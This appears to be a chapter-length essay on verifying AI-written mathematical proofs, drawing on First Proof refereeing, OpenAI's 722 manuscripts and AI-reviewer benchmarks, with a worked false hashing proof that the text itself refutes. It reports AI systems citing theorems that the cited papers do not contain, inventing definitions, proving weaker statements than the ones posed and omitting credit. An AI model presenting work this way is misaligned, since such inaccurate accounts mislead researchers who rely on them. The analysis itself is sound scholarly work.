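A proof can also cite a result that the cited paper does not contain. For Problem 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro stated a "Quoted Theorem" that was essentially the statement it had to prove, and attributed it to Proposition 9.1 of an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had set the problem. The paper is real but contains no such statement. The rest of the proof is a trivial deduction, so a reader who trusted the citation would find nothing wrong. Software that only checks whether a reference exists would also accept it. ChatGPT's answer to Problem 3 relied on two lemmas, both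 attributed to papers that do not contain them.

The same failure can affect definitions. In Problem 10, Momus invented a definition of proper proximality, the property in question, and cited a paper that predates any definition general enough for the problem.

The referees flagged missing or incorrect references in more than half of the 39 solutions, even though the harnesses had tried to check the citations. Many of these were failures to give credit and did not affect the mathematics.

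### Proofs of a different statement

A proof can be valid and still not answer the question. The condition that GPT-5 added in Feldman and Karbasi's test was harmless, but for Problem 4 the UCLA harness proved a much weaker theorem that follows from standard facts. A reader who only checks that each line follows from earlier ones will miss this kind of error, but someone who compares the final theorem with the original question may find it in minutes.

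A Lean proof can also prove something other than the problem as set. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) reports on a contest that accepted solutions in prose or Lean. The evaluation covered four Lean solutions to one of the contest's two conjectures. One was a correct and complete proof, two had major issues and did not formalize the statement of the theorem, and one proved only partial results. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), which tests AI reviewers on proofs from First Proof, adds a separate step before verification in which a model compares the statement proved with the problem as set.

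### Correct proofs of known results

A correct proof passes a full check even if the theorem was already known. An author has to search the literature to find that out, and the lists of open problems that people give to models are not a reliable guide to whether a problem is still open.

The best-known list is Thomas Bloom's online index of problems posed by Paul Erdős, which had 1,105 entries on 31 October 2025, 685 of them marked open. Some of those already had solutions in scattered publications that nobody had connected to the index. In October 2025 Kevin Weil of OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems. OpenAI's researchers soon walked the claim back, according to The Decoder. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) describes ten Erdős problems more modestly, as cases where GPT-5 located solutions already in print,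 which is useful but different from proving a theorem.

In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several Erdős problems, and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, formalized them in Lean. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records that one of the problems, number 397, was a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Neither reading the proof carefully nor checking it with the Lean kernel could have revealed that the problem came from an earlier test.

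A proof of a new theorem can also borrow from earlier work without credit. For Problem 2, ProofCouncil and the UCLA harness both followed Schwartz's 2025 paper closely, down to the labels B, T, D and H, and did not cite it. One of the referees, evidently Schwartz himself, found the omission "pretty shocking". Abouzaid and colleagues judge that a human submission like ProofCouncil's would probably have been rejected immediately. The mathematics was correct, so checking it would not have alerted an author who signed the submission without knowing Schwartz's paper. In Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026), mathematicians made a similar complaint about OpenAI's ten results of August 2026, saying the company had used earlier ideas without proper credit.

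### How many proofs passed

First Proof began less formally, when eleven mathematicians released ten research questions on 5 February 2026, having posted the answers in encrypted form (*First Proof*, 2026). Anyone could try the questions for about a week. Lauren Williams of Harvard, one of the organizers, later estimated that AI had solved six to eight of the ten, but nobody had formally graded the attempts (Johnson, *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*, 2026). Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto put the number at "maybe eight" and said AI had also produced thousands of pages of garbage (*As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, Scientific American).

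These figures count the questions that at least one team solved. The share of correct proofs was clearly much lower. In the organizers' own tests, models returned confidently worded proofs for all ten questions, but only two were correct, according to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*.

One of the wrong proofs passed a fairly serious review. OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten questions, consulted experts and shared its attempts on 14 February. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), posted six days later, reports that at least five of the attempts had a high chance of being correct. The company had also believed its proof for the second question was probably correct, but changed its mind after the organizers' commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians.

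For the second batch the organizers ran the systems themselves and gave each solution to two or three referees. Solutions with small, readily corrected errors needed "minor revisions", and so did correct solutions with bad citations or exposition. If a referee would want to see the correction before trusting it, the solution needed "major revisions". The editors then settled on one verdict for each solution:

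| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost of model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

ProofCouncil returned nothing for Problem 6 because of technical errors, and similar faults corrupted parts of Momus's run.

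Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution (one in the first two columns), but only 17 of the 39 solutions, or 44%, passed. The seven out of ten shows what four systems can do when only the best solution to each problem counts. For a researcher with one proof from one system, the 44% or ChatGPT's five out of ten is a better guide.

At least five of the 22 failed solutions included a statement that they were incomplete, so nobody would accept them by mistake. Half of the other 34 solutions passed. If half of the candidate proofs are right and a checker misses 10% of the wrong ones, the formula from the section on dialogue gives a 91% chance that an accepted proof is right.

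One half may be too low or too high a starting point, depending on the problem. The organizers had chosen questions that several other models failed to answer within thirty minutes, so models should do better on routine lemmas. But every question had a human solution of at most eight pages. A researcher who asks a model to prove a new conjecture doesn't know whether a short proof exists, or even whether the conjecture is true.

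### The Erdős campaign and the 722 manuscripts

AI companies have published larger collections of results, but their denominators are harder to interpret. In early 2026, Google DeepMind worked through 700 problems marked open in Bloom's index. AI systems screened the candidate answers, and human experts evaluated those that remained. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that the campaign addressed 13 problems, five with seemingly new solutions and eight by finding existing solutions in the literature.

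Of the 13 problems that the campaign addressed, eight already had a solution in the literature, so their "open" label was out of date, and five did not. The fraction 13/700 is therefore not a success rate for proofs. Nor is 687 the number of wrong proofs, because it also includes problems for which no candidate reached the experts.

OpenAI's release on 6 October 2026 was much larger, with 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. The manuscripts include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question in theoretical computer science. Many of the proofs came with Lean formalizations, and OpenAI warned that some of those without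 one could contain errors.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing 722. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more manuscripts. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), the changes included repaired proofs, corrected claims, clearer hypotheses and an updated citation. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that he suspected people would find more errors.

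Three withdrawals out of 722 is 0.4%, and it is tempting to read that as an error rate. But the number of errors found depends on how much anyone has checked:

errors found ≈ N × e × a × (1 − m),

where N is the number of manuscripts, e the share that are wrong, a the share that someone has examined, and m the miss rate. Suppose that 10% of the 722 manuscripts are wrong, that the first day's review covered 5% of them and that it missed a fifth of the errors. The expected number of errors found is then 722 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.8, or about three. If the review had instead covered everything and missed nothing, three withdrawals would mean that only three manuscripts were wrong. The observed number fits both cases.

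According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, which draws on the Retraction Watch report, OpenAI found the errors in an internal audit and had released about half of the results without full verification. Those results presumably have a different error rate from the rest, so a single percentage for the whole release would describe neither group. The manuscripts also depend on one another, so one mistake can invalidate several. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that the company published only the results it considered significant enough. Because of this selection, even an exact error rate for the 722 would not apply to the proofs that a researcher gets from a chatbot.

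A reliable estimate of the error rate would need a random sample of manuscripts and a full check of each one. Infobae reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in number theory, his own field, and found seven of them relevant and one formally verified. He was judging their interest more than their correctness. Thirty is also a small sample. If one manuscript in twenty were wrong, a random thirty would contain no wrong ones about 21% of the time.

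Lists of AI successes have the same weakness. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) collects papers that claim to resolve open problems with the help of AI, and cautions that some may contain errors or overlap with earlier work. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) avoids selecting for successes by testing models on a random sample of conjectures made by human mathematicians.

### Whether machine errors are harder to see

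Readers often use the way a human proof is written to decide where to slow down. They tend to expect more detail where the author found the argument difficult, and they distrust a proof with clumsy notation or confused explanations. These habits don't work well on the First Proof solutions. Abouzaid and colleagues report that the machine-written proofs often gave meticulous detail for routine parts and little for the hardest steps. For example, one correct solution to Problem 9 justifies that (d − 1) − b equals d − b − 1.

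The quality of the writing was also a poor guide to correctness. The solution to Problem 8 was clearly written but lacked its main step. The referees agreed that the UCLA harness's solution to Problem 7 was below publication standard, since it was far too long and relied on a word it never defined. Its argument was nevertheless correct. One proof for Problem 6 was entirely correct, but one referee found it quite difficult to check line by line.

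Some mathematicians think machine errors are harder to find than human ones. Litt has noticed models overstating the results they cite and burying a crucial mistake in a tedious calculation. Martin Hairer, a Fields medalist, told Johnson that it takes a lot of effort to convince oneself that a machine's proof is right, and that the text "somehow doesn't write in an honest way". Both have read many such proofs, and OpenAI's mistake about the second question fits what they describe.

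None of this directly compares errors in human proofs with errors in machine proofs. First Proof does not allow a comparison either, because the human and machine solutions went through different review processes. Each human solution had one referee, suggested by its author, and some authors revised their solutions afterwards. Each machine solution had two or three referees, who did not know which system had written it, and could not be revised. A proper test would give the same readers wrong proofs by people and by models, on problems of similar difficulty, and measure how many of each they accept.

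There is also evidence against this. The error in Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem went unnoticed for eleven years, while OpenAI's sign error was found within a day, though a famous company's release attracts closer scrutiny than most papers. Many of Momus's errors were easy to find, and the referees could not parse some of its sentences. The general claim therefore seems unproven, but there is better support for the narrower claim that machine-written proofs fail in places where a reader used to human authors might not look, such as a precise reference to a numbered proposition in a real paper.

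The number of machine-written proofs could be a bigger problem than the subtlety of their errors. OpenAI published a guide of about forty pages to its 722 manuscripts, and Álvaro Lozano-Robledo, a number theorist at the University of Connecticut, found even reading the list of abstracts overwhelming.

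## Reading a proof line by line

The First Proof referees found that a machine-written proof may cover its easiest step in detail and its hardest in one vague sentence. To check such a proof fully, a researcher needs a routine that does not depend on where the text puts its emphasis. One such routine has six stages:

1. Write down the intended theorem, with every quantifier, before reading the proof. Then compare it with the theorem that the proof ends with. This catches proofs of a weaker or different statement.
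2. Draw the dependencies, with an arrow from each hypothesis, lemma and cited result to every place that uses it. This catches circular arguments, unused hypotheses, and lemmas that the proof needs in a stronger form than it establishes.
3. Find the key step, the one that standard methods do not supply. This catches proofs that have only a vague phrase where the main idea should be, and it shows where to spend time.
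4. Justify each inference in writing, naming the earlier lines and the rule that it uses. This catches false steps and gaps.
5. Open each cited source and compare its hypotheses and conclusion with what the proof needs. This catches invented, misquoted and misapplied theorems.
6. Put the proof away and write it out again. This catches steps that the reader accepted only because they read smoothly.

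Comparing two statements comes first because it takes minutes and can end the check, while justifying every inference and opening every source can take days.

Education researchers use the word "warrant" for the reason that justifies moving from one line of a proof to the next. Inglis and Alcock, in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, describe three tasks for the reader: notice that a line needs a warrant, work out which one the author intended, and decide whether it is valid. Authors often leave warrants out, and a reader who supplies one without noticing may be checking a different argument from the one on the page, so it helps to write each warrant down.

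Rewriting the proof goes further than reading it line by line. *Explorable Proofs* (2026), a paper on linking written proofs to formal versions, describes effective reading as active reconstruction, in which the reader works through examples and connects individual steps.

### A false theorem about hashing

A hash function assigns each key, such as a customer number, to one of n bins. A program can then find a key by searching only that key's bin, so its slowest search depends on the maximum load, the number of keys in the fullest bin. If n keys went to independent, uniformly random bins, the maximum load would be of order log n/log log n. But a fully random function takes an extremely large amount of space to describe, as Westover (2023) points out in *On the Relationship Between Several Variants of the Linear Hashing Conjecture*.

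Programmers therefore use functions with less randomness. A random function h is pairwise independent if, for any two different keys x and y and any bins i and j, the probability that h(x) = i and h(y) = j is 1/n². Suppose a researcher asks whether this is enough to keep the maximum load at O(log n/log log n), meaning at most a constant times log n/log log n. A model answers yes, with this proof:

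1. Fix a bin. Let Xᵢ be 1 if key i lands in it and 0 otherwise, and let L = X₁ + … + Xₙ be its load. Each Xᵢ has mean 1/n, so L has mean 1.
2. Since the hash values are independent, the Chernoff bound gives P(L ≥ k) ≤ (e/k)ᵏ for every k > 1.
3. For k = 3 ln n/ln ln n, the right-hand side is at most 1/n².
4. There are n bins, so the probability that any of them holds k or more keys is at most n × 1/n² = 1/n. The maximum load is therefore O(log n/log log n) with probability at least 1 − 1/n.

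The theorem is false, but someone who checks only the calculations will find nothing wrong. Lines 1, 3 and 4 are correct, and the inequality in line 2 is standard.

Writing out the statement in full helps because a short version can be ambiguous. "A pairwise independent function has a small maximum load" could mean that some family of such functions works, that every family works when the keys are random, or that every family works for every set of n keys. The claim in the proof is the third, which is the strongest and the one that is false.

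The dependencies in this proof form a short chain, but it still helps to draw an arrow from the hypothesis to the line that uses it. The proof uses pairwise independence only at line 2, which drops the word "pairwise". Line 2 is also the key step, because only that line gives a bound on the probability of a crowded bin that is small enough to be useful after multiplying by n.

To justify line 2, the reader has to recall how the Chernoff bound works. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative random quantity reaches c times its mean with probability at most 1/c. Applied to e^(tL) for any t > 0, this gives

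P(L ≥ k) ≤ e^(−tk) × E[e^(tL)].

Since Xᵢ is either 0 or 1, e^(tXᵢ) equals 1 + (eᵗ − 1)Xᵢ, and so

E[e^(tL)] = E[(1 + (eᵗ − 1)X₁) × … × (1 + (eᵗ − 1)Xₙ)].

Multiplying out the brackets gives one term for every set of keys, and each term contains the probability that the whole set lands in the bin. Pairwise independence fixes that probability at 1/n² for two keys but does not fix it for three or more, and the Chernoff bound relies on the probabilities for sets of every size.

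Three keys can be pairwise independent without being mutually independent. Suppose one fair coin toss puts key x in bin 0 or bin 1, and a second toss does the same for y. Key z goes in bin 0 if x and y are in the same bin, and in bin 1 otherwise. Any two of the keys are independent, but all three land in bin 0 with probability 1/4 instead of 1/8.

A reader who looks up the Chernoff bound in a textbook will find the same problem, because the usual statement requires the variables to be mutually independent. Rewriting the proof from memory may also expose it, because the reader will need to justify line 2. But someone who already believes that pairwise independence is enough will confidently reproduce the error.

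### What pairwise independence guarantees

A broken proof does not make a theorem false, so the researcher still has to find out what is true. The natural approach is to count collisions, meaning pairs of keys that share a bin. Any two keys collide with probability 1/n, and there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the expected number of collisions is (n − 1)/2. By Markov's inequality, the actual number is below n − 1 with probability at least one half. A bin with M keys contains M(M − 1)/2 collisions by itself, so with probability at least one half the maximum load M satisfies

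M(M − 1)/2 < n − 1.

This limits M to about √(2n). For n = 1,000,000 the limit is 1,414, whereas log n/log log n is about 5, ignoring constants.

A cleverer argument cannot close that gap, because a pairwise independent assignment of keys to bins can still put three keys in one bin every time. Take seven keys and seven bins. Choose three keys at random and put them together in a random bin, then scatter the other four at random over the remaining six bins, with no two together. Three of the 21 pairs collide, so any particular pair collides with probability 1/7, as pairwise independence requires. The other probabilities it requires follow by symmetry.

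The same construction works whenever n = M(M − 1) + 1, with M keys in the crowded bin. For M = 1,001, it gives a pairwise independent function on 1,001,001 keys whose maximum load is always 1,001. Westover also notes that some pairwise independent families have a maximum load of order at least √n. *Lower Bounds for Linear Hashing via Arithmetic Kakeya* (Bakshi, Conway and colleagues, 2026) describes the √n bound as tight for such families in general.

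The proof does work under a stronger hypothesis. Suppose any k keys are independent, where k is a whole number. A given set of k keys lands in a given bin with probability 1/nᵏ, and there are at most nᵏ/k! such sets, so P(L ≥ k) ≤ 1/k!, which is at most (e/k)ᵏ. With k rounded up, line 3 requires any 16 keys to be independent when n = 1,000,000. In general, as Bakshi and colleagues also note, it is enough for any set of order log n/log log n keys to be independent.

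### A citation and a simulation that would hide the error

Suppose the researcher objects to line 2, and the model falls back on a function that textbooks recommend:

h(x) = ((sx + t) mod p) mod n,

where p is a prime larger than every key, and s and t are random. Computer scientists call this linear hashing. The model cites *Linear Hashing Is Optimal* (2025) for a maximum load of O(log n/log log n).

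The paper exists and proves that bound, but for random linear maps, which treat a key as a string of bits and multiply it by a random matrix. Bakshi and colleagues remark that the two kinds of function confusingly share a name. For the textbook function, they prove that some sets of n keys have a maximum load of at least exp(c log n/log log n), for some constant c > 0, whatever the values of s and t. This grows faster than any power of log n, so the model's fallback is false too. A reader would have to open the paper to see that it concerns other functions, because a search for the title would only confirm that the paper exists.

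| Random hash function | Upper bound on maximum load | Value for n = 1,000,000, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|
| Fully random | order log n/log log n | 5 |
| Textbook linear hashing | order (n log n)^(1/3) | 240 |
| Any pairwise independent function | √(2n), with probability at least one half | 1,414 |

Mathias Knudsen proved the cube-root bound. It shows that the textbook function does better than pairwise independence alone guarantees, though nobody knows how much better.

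A simulation might also have reassured the researcher. The obvious program picks a random bin for each of a million keys and reports the fullest one, which usually holds 8 or 9 keys. That result fits the false theorem, but the program has simulated a fully random function. Using a real pairwise independent function would not necessarily help. Bakshi and colleagues cite a result of Chung, Mitzenmacher and Vadhan that such functions behave like fully random ones in several applications if the keys are random enough. To expose the error, the researcher would have to choose a bad family or a bad set of keys, and a researcher who knew how to do that would probably not need the simulation.

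### How well experts check short proofs

Weber (2008), in *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, watched eight mathematicians judge up to eight number theory arguments each. None of them did research in number theory. All eight rejected the three clearly flawed arguments. One of these was a purported proof that infinitely many primes have the form 4k + 1. It relied on the claim that every number of this form has a prime factor of the same form, which is false for 9 = 3 × 3.

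Inglis and Alcock later showed the same three arguments, with three others, to twelve mathematicians at Loughborough University. All twelve rejected the flawed ones. Of the 18 first-year undergraduates in the study, only ten rejected the argument about primes.

Together, the two studies contain 60 verdicts by mathematicians on clearly flawed arguments, with no misses. This is encouraging, but even if all 60 verdicts were independent, a miss rate of 2% would produce a perfect record about 30% of the time. The verdicts also cover only three arguments, none longer than nine lines. Weber's participants spent at most twenty minutes on any proof, whereas mathematicians may spend weeks checking a research paper.

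Weber's record of individual steps is less reassuring. The participants considered 225 assertions and accepted 122 of them immediately, without comment. They rejected 20 and could not decide on six. The other 77 took some thought before the participants accepted them:

| How the participant justified the step | Number of steps |
|---|---|
| A short proof | 15 |
| An informal argument | 33 |
| Examples only | 19 |
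| Other | 10 |

In six of the 19 cases that rested on examples, the participant looked for a counterexample and found none. In two, a single example convinced the participant. One mathematician accepted that 3ᵃ + 1 leaves remainder 2 on division by 8 for every even a, after checking that 3² + 1 = 10. Another was reading about numbers that leave remainder 3 on division by 4, and tested a claim on 8, which is not such a number. Both claims were true. Weber suggests that the participants may have wanted high confidence rather than certainty. High confidence is a sensible goal when reading a colleague's paper, but a full check needs a reason for each step.

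Participants also said that the author's identity affected how they read. Four were more inclined to assume that a doubtful line was wrong if a student had written it. One of them said he usually takes something strange in a student's proof to be nonsense, but looks deeper if a mathematician wrote it. Another said that in an unfamiliar field he would probably just believe a proof, especially a printed one. A model's proof usually looks like a colleague's paper, which encourages readers to be generous. But models make elementary errors that trained mathematicians rarely make, so readers should be as suspicious of a model's proof as they are of a student's.

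### Disagreements about what needs a reason

Inglis and Alcock's twelve mathematicians split almost evenly on the three less clear-cut arguments, with 7, 5 and 6 calling them valid. One argument went straight from "n² is divisible by 3" to "n is divisible by 3". The missing reason is that 3 is prime. Weber's participants had also disagreed about this argument, mostly because they didn't know whether the student who had supposedly written it was allowed to use the theorem about primes.

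Another argument derived the integral of 1/x by taking a limit of the integrals of other powers. One mathematician objected that it gave no definition of the logarithm or the exponential function. Courses usually define the logarithm as that integral and prove the required limit afterwards, so the argument might be circular. A reader who drew the dependencies between the definitions and results would notice this possible circularity.

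Larger samples show a similar mixture. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 research mathematicians about one short calculus proof and found substantial disagreement. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it, and those who rejected it were more confident. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments. According to Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021), 62% accepted a computer-assisted proof and 39% a purely visual one, but more than 98% agreed on the other three, accepting two ordinary textbook proofs and rejecting an argument from examples alone.

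These disagreements seem to be mostly about how much an author may leave out or which methods count as proof, and few are about whether a particular statement is true. An author can often prevent such a dispute by adding a sentence or two that gives the missing reason.

### What readers and referees actually do

Seven of Weber's eight participants worked out what kind of proof they were reading, mainly by looking at its assumptions, before they checked individual lines. Several said they first read through a proof for the big picture. However, when Inglis and Alcock tracked eye movements, they found that the mathematicians had used half of their reading time, on average, before they first looked at a proof's last line. One participant in that study said she typically scanned a proof before reading it line by line, but her eye movements did not fit that description. The proofs were short,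 so there may have been little to scan, but *Watching mathematicians read mathematics*, which used whole research papers, found no evidence of skimming either.

The mathematicians looked back more often than the undergraduates. They moved between lines about 79 times per proof, compared with 53 for the undergraduates, and most of the extra movements were between neighbouring lines. In the argument about primes, the difference was largest where a line needed an unstated warrant. So experts do seem to justify inferences one at a time. Drawing the dependencies first is advice for someone reading a long, unfamiliar proof, and may not describe what experts do with a short one.

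Refereeing is harder to observe. Weber and Mejia-Ramos (2011) distinguish "zooming in", or filling the gaps between successive lines, from "zooming out", or dividing a proof into large moves and judging whether they fit together. A referee who only zooms out could approve a proof with the hashing error, because the proof's outline (bound one bin, then add up over all bins) is good.

In a 2014 survey by the same two researchers, 118 mathematicians said that they commonly read published proofs for insight rather than to check them, and that they consider the reputation of the author and journal. A published proof may therefore have had few careful readers after its referees. The mathematicians gave substantially different answers about refereeing, so how they read published papers is an unreliable guide to how they referee.

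### How small lapses add up

Even a very careful reader will sometimes let an error through. If a proof has N steps, and each has an independent probability q of containing an error that the reader does not notice, then

probability that the proof is sound = (1 − q)ᴺ.

If each step of a 1,000-step proof has an independent 0.1% chance of containing an unnoticed error, the proof has a 37% chance of being sound. Raising that to 95% would require an error rate of about 1 in 20,000 per step. A 100-step proof with the original 0.1% error rate has a 90% chance of being sound.

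A proof also relies on the steps of the proofs it cites, but a full check doesn't normally include proving the cited results again. In January 2020, Zhengfeng Ji, Anand Natarajan, Thomas Vidick, John Wright and Henry Yuen announced a proof that MIP\* = RE. Roughly, this means that a computer with limited time can confirm that a program eventually halts, however long the program runs, by questioning two untrusted, all-powerful machines that share entangled quantum particles. The proof relied on a test that forces the machines to answer consistently with a low-degree polynomial. The argument that the machines could not cheat this test came from a 2016 paper by Vidick.

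Later in 2020 a mistake was found in Vidick's paper that invalidated both that result and the first proof of MIP\* = RE. Checking the citation would not have revealed the mistake, because the paper did state the theorem that the new proof needed, and the error was in the proof of that theorem. In September 2020 the five researchers published *Quantum soundness of the classical low individual degree test*, proving that a variant of the test is secure, which was enough to restore MIP\* = RE.

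### Why mathematics is more reliable than the calculation suggests

The calculation implies that most long theorems in the literature rest on unsound proofs, yet the results that build on them do not constantly collapse. This is partly because an unsound proof can still have a true conclusion. MIP\* = RE needed a replacement for one component of its proof, but the theorem survived. Many errors are much smaller, such as a wrong constant or an omitted special case, and the author can correct them without changing the argument.

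Errors also tend to occur together. One misunderstood definition can spoil five steps. If errors always came in groups of five, an average of one error per proof would mean that at most one proof in five contained an error.

The risk is also unevenly distributed. Suppose that ten of the 1,000 steps are hard and each has a 9% chance of containing an unnoticed error, while the other 990 each have a 0.01% chance. The average is still about 0.1%, and the proof is still sound only 35% of the time. Rechecking the ten hard steps and catching 90% of their remaining errors raises the probability that the proof is sound to 83%. The same effort on ten random steps would barely change it. This is the main practical reason for finding the key steps early.

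Most importantly, mathematicians judge a step by its consequences as well as by the line before it. A false lemma usually implies other false statements, and some of those are easy to recognize. For example, the hashing theorem implies that a maximum load of 1,001 is very unlikely for about a million keys, and a single counterexample refutes this. A human author tests many such consequences while working on a problem for months, and so do people who later use the theorem.

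A new machine-written proof has usually had neither kind of test, so the simple formula may be more accurate for it than for an established theorem.

### Yuen on an AI proof in his own field

Henry Yuen, who co-wrote MIP\* = RE, has described reading a machine-written proof of a theorem he once hoped to prove himself. The theorem is about games in which a referee questions players who cannot communicate but may share entangled particles. Yuen proved in 2016 that if the players' best chance of winning one game is less than 1, their chance of winning many copies at once falls at least polynomially as the number of copies grows. Whether it falls exponentially remained open until OpenAI announced a proof in the summer of 2026.

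Yuen (2026), in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, presumes that the proof is correct, partly because it supposedly has a Lean formalization. He writes, "Maybe it'll take me an afternoon to check all the calculations". That check would not explain why anyone would have expected this approach to work. It also would not answer his questions about whether some broader theory makes it obvious, what else the techniques can prove, and what the proof reveals about quantum information. The Lean proof does not answer them either, and he says it gives him no understanding.

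The specialist who estimated an afternoon had not yet done the work. The proof starts where his own 2016 paper stopped, so he already knew the setting and the obstacle. A researcher from another field would have to learn both first.

The knowledge that Yuen lacks can also make a check more reliable. In the hashing example, someone who knows that the Chernoff bound gets its strength from independence among large sets of keys will distrust line 2 before calculating anything, while someone who knows only the formula has to remember to check its hypothesis.

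Yuen could at least tell where the new idea was. He complains that the paper explains routine preparation at length, then introduces its key technical step, a transformation that aligns a collection of quantum states, deep in Section 4 and without comment. When people write like this, he normally wonders what they are trying to hide. A reader without his background might have given Section 4 no more attention than the rest. He questioned ChatGPT for about an hour, found its mix of jargon from several fields frustrating, and ended by asking to hear from experts who recognize the calculations.

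## Numerical tests and AI reviewers

Besides reading a proof line by line, a researcher can test the statement on particular cases or ask a second language model to find errors in the proof. Either check may take only minutes and expose a wrong proof early, but a proof that passes both may still be wrong.

### What tests can refute

A single counterexample refutes a claim about all cases. Suppose a function f of n random bits takes the values 1 and −1 equally often. Each bit is then erased independently with a fixed probability, and an observer guesses the value of f from the remaining bits. Researchers had asked whether majority vote is always the easiest such function to guess. *Evaluating Frontier LLMs on PhD-Level Mathematical Reasoning* reports that GPT-5 Pro suggested a function of five bits that is easier to guess than the five-bit majority for an erasure parameter of 0.40. Each bit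 ends up as 1, −1 or missing, so there are only 3⁵ = 243 cases to add up. The researchers who prompted GPT-5 Pro did the sum by hand, so the result does not depend on trusting the search that produced the function.

Exact computation can also confirm a claim about finitely many cases. For example, about 600 million Boolean functions of five bits take each of their two values equally often, and a computer could try them all. The number of such functions rises to about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ for six bits.

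A search that finds no counterexample is harder to interpret, because the result depends on which cases it tried. The false theorem about hashing is an example. Its proof claims that some bin holds at least 3 ln n/ln ln n keys with probability at most 1/n. The construction that refuted it always puts M of n = M(M − 1) + 1 keys in one bin, so it contradicts this claim only once M reaches the bound:

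| Keys (n) | Keys always in one bin (M) | 3 ln n/ln ln n |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 8.8 |
| 21 | 5 | 8.2 |
| 43 | 7 | 8.5 |
| 57 | 8 | 8.7 |
| 73 | 9 | 8.8 |

Someone who knew this construction but stopped at 57 keys would have found nothing wrong.

The theorem itself was only that the maximum load is O(log n/log log n). No finite computation can confirm or refute that, because the O allows any constant, and some constant is large enough for any finite list of values. The difference between two growth rates may also appear only at very large n. For example, n^1.1 is smaller than n log₂ n for every n from 3 to about 5 × 10¹⁷, so no feasible experiment would show which of them describes an algorithm's running time. An author who wants to test an asymptotic claim should first get explicit constants from the proof and test those.

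Random sampling has a similar weakness. If an inequality fails on a fraction φ of its inputs, N random inputs all miss the failure with probability (1 − φ)ᴺ. For example, an inequality in ten variables between 0 and 1 might fail only when all of them are below 0.1. The failures then make up one part in 10¹⁰ of the inputs, so a million random points have about a one in 10,000 chance of finding one, though setting every variable to 0 finds one immediately. A better test usually starts with extreme cases and then uses a program to search for the inputs that bring the two sides closest together.

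If a model wrote the search program, a bug could also explain why the program found no counterexample. An easy control is to change the claim so that it is false in a known way and check whether the program finds a counterexample.

### What an AI reviewer receives and returns

An AI reviewer receives the statement, the proof and a set of instructions. Sometimes it also gets the cited papers, or a correct proof for comparison. It returns a verdict, usually with a list of alleged errors.

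The simplest arrangement is one grading pass. Because a model's answer varies from run to run, many systems make several passes and combine the verdicts. If each pass has an independent 25% chance of accepting a wrong proof, requiring two of three passes to accept lowers that chance to 16%, and requiring three of four lowers it to 5%. Requiring all of eight passes to accept lowers it to almost zero.

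The prompt also matters, because a model asked for a general opinion may look only for something that seems wrong. Some prompts therefore ask the model to attack the proof. For the hardest of its tests, *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* tells the reviewer to confirm that every object is well defined, look up cited definitions on the web, check how the proof uses each cited result, and try to construct counterexamples. A researcher can also give the proof to a model from another company, which may have different weaknesses.

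### Wrong acceptances and wrong rejections

A reviewer can accept a wrong proof or reject a right one, and a single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish these errors. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured them separately. Experts with PhD-level training judged 888 machine-written proofs of problems from undergraduate courses to doctoral qualifying exams. Eleven model configurations then each reviewed the proofs four times.

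The formula from the section on dialogue assumed that the checker accepts every right proof. If it accepts only a share v of them, the probability that an accepted proof is right becomes pv/(pv + (1 − p)m). The last two columns of the table apply this to the measured rates of four of the models:

| Reviewer | Right proofs accepted (v) | Wrong proofs accepted (m) | Accepted proof is right, if p = 0.5 | Accepted proof is right, if p = 0.2 |
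|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9% | 26.7% | 75% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 29.4% | 73% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 51.0% | 65% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 62.1% | 61% | 28% |

A rejection from Claude Opus 4.8 is therefore strong evidence that a proof is wrong, but an acceptance is only weak evidence that it is right. If half of the proofs reviewed are right, only 9% of those it rejects are right, compared with 22% of those GPT-5.5 rejects.

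These miss rates are probably higher than they would be for a random sample of machine-written proofs. Kong and colleagues discarded proofs that were trivial to judge and kept plausible ones on which repeated runs of a smaller model disagreed. But a proof that has survived a long dialogue is also plausible, so the rates may be a fair estimate for the proofs that authors most need to check.

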